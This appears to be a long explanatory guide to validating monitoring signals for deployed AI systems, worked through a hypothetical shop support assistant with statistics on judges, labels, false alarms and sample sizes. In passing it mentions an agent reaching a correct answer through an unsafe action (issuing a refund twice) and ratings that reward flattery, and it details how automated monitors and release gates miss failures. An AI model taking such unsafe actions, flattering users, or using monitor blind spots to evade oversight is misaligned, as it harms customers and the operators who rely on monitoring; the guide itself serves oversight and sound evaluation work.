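# How to validate monitoring signals that indicate stress or failure in deployed AI systems

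## Monitoring signals, stress and failure

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring it while people use it, to learn whether it still does its job. Tests before release cannot answer that question. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two reasons: developers run most such tests in controlled environments that leave out the variety of real use, and an AI system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. So after release, operators count errors, time replies, compare this week's questions with last month's and read complaints.

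Any of these numbers can change while the system is healthy, and all of them can stay steady while it fails. Validating a signal means gathering evidence that changes in it correspond to real problems and that it stays steady only when the system is healthy.

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a support assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions about orders, deliveries and refunds. Before replying, the assistant looks up the order in the shop's database, and it retries if the lookup fails. It handles 10,000 conversations a day. When the system is healthy, 2% of them, or 200 a day, contain a wrong answer, such as a nonexistent refund deadline. Under the shop's written service standard, on any day at most 3% of conversations may contain a wrong answer and at least 95% of replies must arrive within ten seconds.

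### Telling stress from failure

A monitoring signal is a quantity that operators record from a running system as evidence of its condition. Its baseline is the set of values it takes while they know, or assume, that the system is healthy. If a fault was already present when the baseline was recorded, the fault becomes part of what counts as normal. In the shop's baseline, the typical reply takes two seconds and 1% of database lookups need a retry.

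A failure is output or service that falls below a standard stated in advance. Setting the standard beforehand prevents anyone from loosening it after a bad week. One conversation with a wrong answer is a failed output, and a day on which more than 3% of conversations contain one is a failed service. A healthy assistant can still produce 200 failed outputs a day, so detecting single wrong answers is a different task from detecting bad days.

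Stress is a condition in which the system still meets its standard but with less margin than usual. Suppose that on Monday the order database slows down under heavy load. Lookups time out and the assistant repeats them, so retries climb from 1% to 8% of lookups. The typical reply now takes six seconds, and the share of replies that arrive within the ten-second limit falls from 99% to 96%. The system is under stress, but reviewers who read a sample of conversations still find about 2% wrong. By Wednesday the system is failing. The retries run out, the assistant starts answering without the order record, and wrong answers reach 5% of conversations, or 500 a day.

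Reply times and retries look bad on both days, so the shop can tell the days apart only by checking the answers themselves. It needs to do this because on Monday it has time to add database capacity, while on Wednesday it should probably hand customers over to staff.

A system can also fail without being under stress first. If the shop changes its refund policy and nobody updates the assistant's documents, the assistant still replies quickly and doesn't need to repeat any lookups, but its answers about refunds are wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes such silent failures, in which the system remains available and returns technically valid responses while their quality deteriorates.

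### Kinds of signal

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and listed eleven types of input that monitors use. Five broad kinds cover most of what a monitor would use for a system like the support assistant.

Service measures are the errors, latency (the time to reply), load and cost per conversation that ordinary software monitoring records. They are immediate, exact and easy to collect, but they carry almost no information about whether an answer is true.

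The shop can track input data, such as the length and language of customers' messages or the share that concern refunds. A lasting change in these is one type of drift, a change over time in the system's inputs or outputs. This type of drift shows that customers are asking different things, which may or may not make the assistant perform worse.

Outputs give more direct evidence of quality. The shop can count how often the assistant declines to answer or hands over to a person. It can also use a judge, an automated checker that is often a language model, to mark each answer as acceptable or not. The judge can also make mistakes, so operators have to check its verdicts.

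User feedback includes ratings, complaints and customers who come back with the same question. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review by largely the same team, classes reliance on this feedback as manual monitoring, alongside engineers' periodic inspections. The feedback is limited by who responds. According to Rao and colleagues, a participant in a NIST workshop warned that people will either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. A customer who is confidently given a false refund deadline may also not complain, because they may not know it is wrong.

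Conversation reviews are the most accurate source of labels, which are trusted verdicts such as "wrong answer". A person reads a sample of conversations and labels each one. If the system is an agent, meaning it acts through software tools as well as talking, the reviewer also needs a record of the steps it took. The final reply can hide needless loops and invalid tool calls, and Naveed and colleagues point out that an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. For example, the shop's assistant might issue a refund twice and then truthfully tell the customer that the refund is on its way.

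Most monitoring signals that are quick and inexpensive to collect are only indirectly related to the outcome operators care about. Operators rely on them because more direct signals are slow and expensive to collect. Because these signals are indirect, they need to be checked against labels.

### Four claims behind an alarm

Whoever acts on an alarm usually relies on four claims at once. Each can be false even when all those above it are true.

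1. **The number really moved.** Reviewers read 100 conversations and find three wrong answers where they expected two. The rate seems to have risen by half, but a perfectly healthy assistant gives three or more wrong answers in about a third of such samples.
2. **The system changed, rather than its surroundings.** Suppose the assistant gets 6% of refund questions wrong and 1% of everything else. With refunds at a fifth of the traffic, the overall rate is 2%. After a big sale, refunds make up two fifths of the traffic and the overall rate is 3%. The rise is real, and yet the assistant handles each type of question exactly as well as before.
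3. **The change harms outcomes.** The shop instructs the assistant to write shorter replies, and an alarm on reply length goes off. The system did change, but customers get the same correct answers in fewer words.
4. **The cause is known.** Wrong answers jump on the day a new model goes live. The shop restores the old model and the errors continue, because a courier had changed its date format on the same night.

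The sale in the second item is a confounder, which is a factor that moves the signal and that operators can mistake for a change in the system's condition. More customers do get wrong answers that week, so the shop has a problem, but restoring an earlier version of the assistant would not fix it.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which several of these claims are in doubt at once. A website uses a model to predict which customers are about to leave, and an alert goes off when page visits from younger users drop suddenly. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case nothing is wrong. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the data format upstream and corrupted the visit data reaching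 the model, in which case engineers must repair the pipeline. The alert looks the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to consult error logs, the age of the stored data, the campaign calendar and market news to choose between waiting, retraining and repairing.

The example is constructed, but Leest and colleagues conclude from practitioners' reports that some shifts in the data are harmless and that some failures never show up as a shift. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 31 report difficulty isolating the root cause of a problem among a system's many components, which makes it the most frequently reported challenge. Many teams can therefore probably tell that something has changed well before they can tell why.

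### Chance, false alarms and power

Statistics first helps test whether the number really changed. Suppose reviewers label a random sample of 1,000 of Tuesday's conversations and find 30 with a wrong answer. An assistant working normally would average 20 per sample, but random sampling might give 17 one day and 24 another.

The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, so the true rate of wrong answers is still 2%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A healthy assistant gives 30 or more wrong answers in about one sample in 48, so the p-value is 0.021. This is not the probability that the assistant is healthy, which also depends on how often it breaks down. If it breaks down only once in several years, an unlucky sample on a healthy day may still be the more likely explanation.

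A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. For 30 wrong answers in 1,000, the 95% interval is about 2.1% to 4.3%, or between 210 and 430 wrong conversations a day for the shop. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The whole range is just above the healthy 2%, which is decent evidence of a rise. But it includes rates on both sides of the shop's 3% limit, so the sample isn't enough to tell whether the service has failed. With three wrong answers in only 100 conversations, the observed rate would still be 3%, but the interval would be about 1% to 8.5%. That range includes the healthy 2%, so even a rise would be uncertain.

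To turn such samples into alarms, the shop needs a rule that it fixes beforehand. Say that it sends an alert whenever reviewers find 29 or more wrong answers in the day's 1,000. How the rule performs depends on the true rate:

| True share of wrong answers | Wrong conversations a day | Chance of an alert that day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (healthy) | 200 | 3% |
| 2.5% | 250 | 23% |
| 3% | 300 | 60% |
| 4% | 400 | 97% |

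A false alarm is an alert raised when the condition it is meant to detect is absent, which here means an alert on a healthy day. Under this rule, the shop gets a false alarm on about one healthy day in thirty. The other rows show the rule's power, which is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size if the change is present. The rule will almost certainly catch a doubling of the error rate but will usually miss a rise to 2.5%, which means 50 extra customers a day get wrong answers.

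If the shop lowers the threshold to 26, the chance of catching a rise to 3% goes up to about 80%, but false alerts also become more frequent, occurring on about one healthy day in nine. Labelling more conversations improves both figures but takes more of the reviewers' time.

All these figures assume that the sample is random, the labels are correct, and each conversation has the same independent chance of going wrong. Real traffic does not fully meet these assumptions. If the mix of questions varies from day to day, the healthy rate will vary too, and false alarms will be more frequent than the table suggests. NIST summarises AI 800-3, another of its documents, as arguing that language-model evaluations are more statistically valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results.

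### What NIST found about current practice

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026) surveys how people monitor deployed AI systems and where they struggle. In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside specialists, and one for 157 participants through the NIST AI Consortium. (The report puts the total at over 250, but these counts add up to 216.) Center staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the report's anonymous quotations are near-verbatim. They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and workshop suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the statements by theme.

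This method reveals what practitioners worry about, but it cannot show how often monitors miss failures or raise false alarms. The literature search included only papers released by June 2025.

The sorting produced six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Category | Question | For the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of wrong answers |
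| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Reply times and retries |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers understand the answers and can use them |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to trick it into paying refunds |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether refund answers respect consumer law |
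| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers consistently get worse help |

Rao and colleagues note that the categories overlap in places. They found that people were more concerned with how to measure functionality well than with what to measure, and several of the gaps they describe are central to validation.

One such gap is the lack of baselines and thresholds. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Without a baseline, nobody can show that a metric has changed. Leest and colleagues describe how engineers in many organisations write alert rules from their own judgement, such as a warning when the fraction of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and leave their reasoning in chat threads or personal notes. Such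 a rule may work well, but once its author has left, nobody can say what problem the ten percent threshold was meant to detect.

Ground truth, meaning reliable labels to compare outputs with, is also scarce. Rao and colleagues cite literature that describes labels after deployment as often late, costly or unavailable, and for open-ended text there may be no dependable reference for a correct answer. This weakens the claim that a change harms anyone, since the shop cannot count wrong answers that nobody has identified.

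One participant said that measuring and recording uncertainty was extremely important and "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". This is one person's view, but the report does list uncertainty and variability in results among the barriers common to all six categories. If an operator records "3% wrong" without the sample size, readers can't tell whether that was 3 errors in 100 or 30 in 1,000.

Evidence on monitoring tools is also thin. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Many of the 45 are vendors' websites, where readers would not usually expect a formal study, and a tool without a published evaluation may still be good. But an organization that buys such a tool will generally have to test for itself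 whether the alarms indicate real problems.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May 2026 workshop, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the activities still to come. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency intends to examine how monitoring and logging should change to help detect and investigate AI incidents, and that separate work could establish common concepts for tracing and observing how AI systems behave.

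## Does the signal match real failures?

Suppose the shop adds a judge that reads every conversation and flags those in which it finds a wrong answer. On a healthy day it flags 650 of the 10,000 conversations, or 6.5%. Only 200 conversations actually contain a wrong answer, but the shop doesn't know that. To interpret the 650 flags, the shop has to compare some of the judge's verdicts with labels.

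### Labelling a sample

Only 2% of conversations contain a wrong answer, so reviewers who read a single random sample would see few failures. The shop instead draws separate random samples of 300 of the 650 flagged conversations and 700 of the 9,350 unflagged ones. The flagged sample shows how many flags are correct. The unflagged sample shows how many wrong answers the judge misses, which a team that reviews only flagged conversations cannot measure.

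Reviewers should label the 1,000 conversations in shuffled order and without seeing the judge's verdicts, because a reviewer who knows that a conversation was flagged may look harder for a fault. The shop also has to write down what counts as a wrong answer before labeling starts, such as whether a correct refund deadline with a broken link counts.

Two reviewers should independently label some of the same conversations to show how reliable the labels are. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when failures are rare. If each reviewer marked a random 2% of conversations as wrong without reading them, they would still agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If reviewers each mark 2% of conversations as wrong and agree on 98% of all conversations, their kappa is (98 − 96.1) / (100 − 96.1),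 or about 0.49. A low kappa often means that the written standard is unclear.

Disagreement among reviewers also limits how well any judge can score. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge in production whose operators label about 300 items a week, spread across the judge's possible decisions. They score the judge and each human rater against the same majority label, and use the raters' disagreement as the benchmark for the judge. This comparison is sensible, although it slightly favours the raters if their own votes count towards the majority.

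Say the shop's reviewers find a wrong answer in 74 of the 300 flagged conversations and in 3 of the 700 unflagged ones. Scaled up to the whole day, that is about 160 of the 650 and 40 of the 9,350:

| | Wrong answer | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags (160 of 200, or 80%). Specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it leaves unflagged (9,310 of 9,800, or 95%). The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are real failures (160 of 650, or about 25%).

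Without the scaling, the sample overstates the judge's sensitivity. The judge flagged 74 of the 77 wrong conversations in the raw sample, or 96%, but the shop had sampled flagged conversations much more heavily than unflagged ones.

The sensitivity figure is also the least certain of the three, since it depends on only three missed failures. A 95% interval for 3 in 700 is about 0.1% to 1.2%, which means 8 to 117 missed failures a day and a sensitivity of 58% to 95%. Labelling more unflagged conversations narrows this range slowly. Introducing known faults, covered in a later section, is another way to measure sensitivity.

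### Why most flags are false

Three quarters of the judge's flags are false, even though it is right about 95% of acceptable conversations, because the base rate (the share of all cases that are failures) is low. Acceptable conversations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so flagging 5% of the acceptable ones produces more flags than catching 80% of the wrong ones.

The positive predictive value therefore changes with the base rate even if the judge does not. At a failure rate of 4% it would be 40%, and at 0.2% about 3%. If a vendor tested the same judge on a set in which half the conversations were wrong, 94% of the flags would be real, but that figure would not apply to the shop's own conversations.

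Overall accuracy is also a poor summary. The judge is correct for 94.7% of conversations, but a judge that never flagged anything would be correct for 98%.

Whether 25% is good enough depends on what the shop does with the flags. Staff who read all 650 flagged conversations find 160 wrong answers, and they would have to read 8,000 randomly chosen conversations to find as many. If the shop instead transfers the customer to a person at every flag, it interrupts 490 good conversations a day.

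### Failures that a judge misses as a group

A judge with an average sensitivity of 80% can still miss almost every failure of one type. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's deployed agent for ordering food and drink. A program generated varied conversations with the agent, and people reviewed the full transcripts. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated gate that could block a release failed none of them, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

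The judge was better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. It mostly missed faults that a reader can find only by comparing several turns, such as an item in the cart that nobody ordered or an order placed without clear confirmation.

The judge had detected many of these faults. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the confirmation step or the cart. But its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the scores reached the gate anyway, because engineers had built it to respond only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks.

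This is one company's account of its own product, and its counts of defects and conversations can't be used together to calculate a precise sensitivity. Still, it shows why a team should validate the whole process, from the conversation to the alert that people act on, and not just the model in the middle. The shop can guard against the same problem by counting missed failures separately for refunds, deliveries and long conversations.

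### From flag rate to failure rate

Once the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate how many conversations are wrong from the flag rate alone. Flags come from two places, the wrong conversations that the judge catches and the acceptable ones that it flags by mistake. If *r* is the true share of wrong conversations, then:

flag rate = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

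Collecting the terms that contain *r* gives:

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + *r* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for *r* gives:

*r* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. For the shop it gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. The judge would still flag 5% of a flawless assistant's conversations, so only the 1.5 points above that are evidence of failures, and dividing by 0.75 allows for the failures the judge misses.

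The denominator, often written *J*, measures how much the judge's verdict depends on the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. The formula is undefined when *J* is 0. Zhang and colleagues' gate flagged nothing, so its *J* is 0 and the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

A flag rate below 5% would give the shop a negative estimated failure rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had the same problem with a judge whose specificity was 96.8%, and set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the raw rate fell below 3.2%. Such a zero could mean that nothing is wrong, but it could equally mean that the specificity figure is out of date.

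The correction is also very sensitive to errors in specificity. If specificity is actually 94% instead of 95%, the flag rate rises by about one point and the corrected failure rate by 1.3 points, from 2% to 3.3%. That error alone would put the shop over its 3% limit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty as well as the sampling error in the flag rate. Including this uncertainty can change a conclusion. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two experimental conditions had an interval from about −15 to +20 percentage points, too wide to show which condition scored higher.

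If people have to label conversations anyway, the shop could estimate the failure rate directly from those labels, without the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge with correction gives a better estimate than the same number of labels used directly. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half of all outputs are failures, and it disappears as failures become rare. At a 2% failure rate, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 98% to meet their condition, and the shop's judge falls far short of that. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of answers, and none met the condition, although one did on a different benchmark.

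### Combining judge verdicts with labels

Participants in the NIST workshops asked how human annotation should work alongside a model used as a judge, and Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial answer by introducing a way to supplement a small set of real measurements with many machine predictions. The resulting confidence intervals are valid no matter how poor the predictions are.

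The shop's reviewers label a random 1,000 of the day's conversations and find 20 wrong, while the judge flags 65 of the same 1,000, so the judge's rate is 4.5 percentage points too high. The judge also flags 6.5% of the other 9,000 conversations, and subtracting 4.5 points gives an estimated error rate of 2%. This method uses the labels to correct the judge's bias and the judge's flags to add information from the conversations that nobody read.

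A biased judge therefore does no harm to the average, but a noisy one makes the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out the formula:

estimate = λ × (judge's flag rate on unlabelled cases) + average of (label − λ × judge's verdict) on labelled cases

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value for the shop is about 0.2. Suppose 23 of its 1,000 labelled conversations are wrong, and the judge flagged 72 of the 1,000 instead of the usual 65. The extra flags suggest that the sample was a little worse than the day as a whole, so the method lowers the estimate from 2.3% to about 2.15%.

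The table compares what 1,000 labels achieve under each approach, using the shop's numbers and the usual large-sample formulas:

| Use of 1,000 labels | 95% margin around a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|
| Measure the judge's error rates, then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction | ± 2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | ± 1.5 points |
| Labels alone, from a random sample | ± 0.9 points |
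| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ± 0.8 points |
| Labels from 300 flagged and 700 unflagged conversations, scaled up | ± 0.6 points |

When failures are this rare, the judge is most useful for selecting which conversations people read. The simple scaling from the start of this section works better than every formula that came after it.

The Rogan–Gladen correction lets the shop reuse old labels, an advantage the table leaves out. Suppose the shop collected its labels when the failure rate was 2%, and the rate then doubles to 4%, which raises the flag rate to 8%. The correction with the old error rates gives the correct 4%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels subtracts the old 4.5 points and gives 3.5%, or only 2.3% with λ at 0.2. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen estimate also stayed unbiased when the failure rate differed between labelled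 and live data, while the alternatives did not. So prediction-powered inference needs labels from the period in question.

Reusing a judge's measured error rates is only safe if those rates stay the same, and they can depend on which model's answers the judge reads. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two language models on biology questions. One judge had a *J* of 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. Using one set of error rates for both models can produce a confident result in the wrong direction, as it did in this example. When the shop replaces the model behind its assistant, it should measure the judge's error rates again before comparing the old model with the new one.

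### When the judge changes

Suppose the flag rate rises from 6.5% to 8%. Failures may have doubled, or the assistant may be as good as before while the judge has become slightly stricter, with its specificity falling from 95% to 93.5%.

| | Healthy | Failures double | Only the judge changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conversations | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Real flags | 160 | 320 | 160 |
| False flags | 490 | 480 | 637 |
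| Flag rate | 6.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Failure rate after correction with the old error rates | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 40% | 20% |

The correction cannot separate the two cases because it assumes the old specificity still holds. Reviewers can tell them apart by labeling a small random sample of flagged conversations. Out of 100, they should find about 40 that were wrongly flagged in the first case and 20 in the second.

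Judges do change in this way, since many are models that another company hosts and updates. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes keeping a set of human-labelled cases, called anchors, and rescoring them with the current judge at regular intervals. The anchors and their labels never change, so if the judge's scores on them shift by more than its usual run-to-run variation, the judge must have changed. If the shop kept 2,000 acceptable conversations as anchors, the judge would flag about 100 of them before the change and 130 after it.

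Li ran two sequential tests in parallel, one on the live scores and one on the anchors (the section on repeated monitoring explains these tests). If the anchor test raises an alarm before the live test or within a set window after it, the method attributes the problem to the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method detected a judge change in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it also lowered the live scores, and the method attributed it correctly in 110 of 120 runs. When the judge and the system get worse together, the method tends to report only the judge's problem, so a team that gets this result still has to check the product.

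Anchors also cannot show that the judge's work has changed. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that an unchanged judge agrees less with human reviewers because of new kinds of cases or new policies. If the shop starts selling furniture, the judge may be poor at checking answers about delivery slots for sofas, even though its scores on last year's anchors stay the same. The shop needs the anchors to detect changes in the judge and a regular sample of fresh labels to detect changes in what the judge reads.

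### Ratings, complaints and angry words

Customers' reactions cost almost nothing to collect and come from people who know what they wanted, but few customers respond, and those who do are not typical.

Suppose half of the 200 customers with a wrong answer notice it and one in ten of those clicks thumbs-down, while one in 200 of everyone else clicks thumbs-up. The shop gets 10 bad ratings and about 50 good ones, so a sixth of its ratings are bad even though only 2% of conversations had a wrong answer. The 100 customers who believed a false answer count as satisfied. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system in which raw feedback put quality at 34% and a corrected estimate put it at 83%. The paper calls such data "missing not at random" because whether a person leaves a rating depends on the quality the rating should measure.

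Post-stratification, which that work builds on, solves part of the problem. The operator splits conversations into groups, estimates quality within each, and averages the estimates, weighting each group by its share of all conversations. If refund customers leave ratings ten times as often as others, this keeps them from dominating the result. It doesn't help if refund customers who got wrong answers are more likely to leave ratings than those who got right ones.

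Complaints also arrive late. A customer who was given a false refund deadline complains weeks later, when the shop refuses the refund, so complaints should be counted by the date of the conversation and divided by the number of conversations that day. Ratings also measure whether people liked an answer, so they can reward flattery. A later section covers this problem in the 2025 release of GPT-4o.

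Some operators search users' messages for signs of frustration. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked code from its programming assistant, Claude Code. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the code appears to scan users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". The scan uses fixed text patterns instead of a language model. Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, described the result as a product health metric that shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Anthropic did not comment to the magazine.

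A signal like this is quick and consistent, and it might well catch a bad release. It misses people who are politely unhappy, who write in a language the patterns don't cover, or who just leave, and it wrongly flags people who are swearing at their own code. These errors don't matter much for a trend if their proportions stay constant, but a release that attracts new users can change them. The shop would validate this detector as it did the judge, by having people label random samples of matching and non-matching messages.

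Automated judges can also mistake a lack of complaints for success. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, used a language model to judge transcripts of its own staff working with Claude Code. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user quit without objecting.

Despite its biases, user feedback can contain information that a judge lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models rewrote answers with or without the user's feedback. The rewrites without feedback fixed the problem less often, yet an automated judge preferred them in most settings. If the shop's judge passes a conversation but the customer objects, it is worth sending to a reviewer.

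### Warnings before a failure

The shop watches database retries because it hopes they increase before wrong answers do. For a signal like this, it has to know how long before a failure the warning comes and how often a warning is followed by no failure.

To test a signal against real failures, the shop fixes a warning rule, such as retries exceeding 5% for an hour, and applies it to a year of records, including quiet periods. It also decides in advance what counts as a useful warning. Adding database capacity takes two hours, so the shop counts only warnings that come between two and 48 hours before a failure. Suppose there were eight failures that year, and the rule gave useful warning of six. It also gave 30 warnings with no failure afterwards. The rule caught 75% of the failures, but only 6 of its 36 warnings, or 17%, came before one. With so few failures, the 75% is uncertain, and its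 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 97%.

If the shop had looked only at the days before its eight failures, it would have seen retries rising before most of them and missed all 30 false alarms. It could then have estimated the probability of a warning given a failure, but might have mistaken it for the probability of a failure given a warning, which also depends on the false alarms.

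*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows another way that studying only failures can mislead. The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of treating a small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as a small chance that an accused person who matches it is innocent. The paper applies this idea to ecology, where researchers try to predict sudden collapses of lakes, reefs and fisheries. The theory is that a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow (rising variance) and each measurement becomes more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation).

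Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept all conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point and any collapse happened by chance. Many of the 266 runs that collapsed showed rising variance and autocorrelation just beforehand, a higher share than among runs chosen regardless of outcome. A population that dies out by chance does so through an unusual series of losses, which can look like a warning. During those losses, however, the population was still more likely to recover than to collapse.

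If the shop examines its many signals just before its worst days, it will tend to find unusual movements in some of them, even if none of the signals can predict failures. It should test any pattern it finds this way on later data, including days without a failure.

Early-warning statistics have performed poorly in tests that include uneventful periods. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to an abrupt change and 242 that did not. They prepared the data in the way that most favored the indicators on the changing lakes, but most indicators still did no better than chance. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals without any such change.

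Earlier warnings tend to bring more false alarms. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports warnings up to 16 days ahead with an alarm threshold of one standard deviation, but more than half were false positives. At two standard deviations, the false-positive rate fell to about 10%, and the method still detected up to 65% of the real cases. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) recommends plotting this trade-off as a curve that shows the share of failures caught against the share of false alarms at every threshold. The team running the AI system can then choose a threshold by weighing the harm of a missed failure against that of a needless call to an engineer.

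The strongest evidence for these signals comes from an experiment in which researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake that they left alone (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). The warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. The shop could run a similar test on two copies of its assistant, slowly reducing the database capacity of one while the other runs normally, and recording how long retries rise before the answers go wrong. An outdated refund policy would give no such warning because it has no gradual build-up to detect.

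## Comparing a system with its baseline once

Suppose the shop switches to a new version of its language model on the first of June. To find out whether wrong answers have become more common, the shop compares a sample of conversations from May with a sample from June. It makes this comparison once, after reviewers have labeled both samples. If reviewers checked the result every morning and stopped as soon as it looked bad, they would raise many more false alarms, a problem which the next section discusses.

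### Setting the sample size

Before anyone labels a conversation, the shop has to decide on the smallest change that matters. This is a judgement about customers and costs that can't be derived from statistics. The healthy rate is 2% and the service standard allows 3%, so the shop picks a rise of one percentage point, or 100 more wrong conversations a day.

If *p*₁ is the rate before the change and *p*₂ the rate after it, the shop needs about this many labels in each period:

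*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in the two samples. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 3,800 labelled conversations in each period.

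| Rise to detect | Labels per period, 80% power | Labels per period, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 | 18,500 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 | 5,100 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,100 | 1,500 |

Halving the change that the shop wants to detect nearly quadruples the number of labels it needs. At two minutes per conversation, even the 7,600 labels in the middle row take over 250 hours. The shop can reduce this by using its judge to choose which conversations people read, as in the previous section. If 30% of the labels go to flagged conversations and the results are scaled up, about 1,550 labels per period give the same precision.

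### Reporting the difference

Suppose reviewers label 3,800 random conversations from each month and find 76 wrong answers in May and 114 in June. The rates are 2% and 3%, a difference of one percentage point. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one pair of samples to another, is:

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

This comes to 0.36 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.7 points, so the 95% interval for the rise is 0.3 to 1.7 points, or 30 to 170 more wrong conversations a day.

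The p-value is 0.005, but the interval is more useful. It excludes zero, which is good evidence of a rise. It also includes values above and below one point, the size of rise the shop decided to care about, so the shop can't yet tell whether the rise is that large. The shop might still go back to the old version if doing so is easy.

If reviewers had found 95 wrong answers in June, the interval would run from −0.2 to 1.2 points. The p-value would be above 0.05, and someone might report "no significant change", even though a rise of more than one point would still be plausible.

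The interval also covers only the size of the difference, and June's customers may simply have asked harder questions, which a later section discusses.

### Why the interval is often too narrow

The formula assumes that conversations are independent and share one fixed error rate, as the figures in the first section did. Common violations of these assumptions make the interval too narrow.

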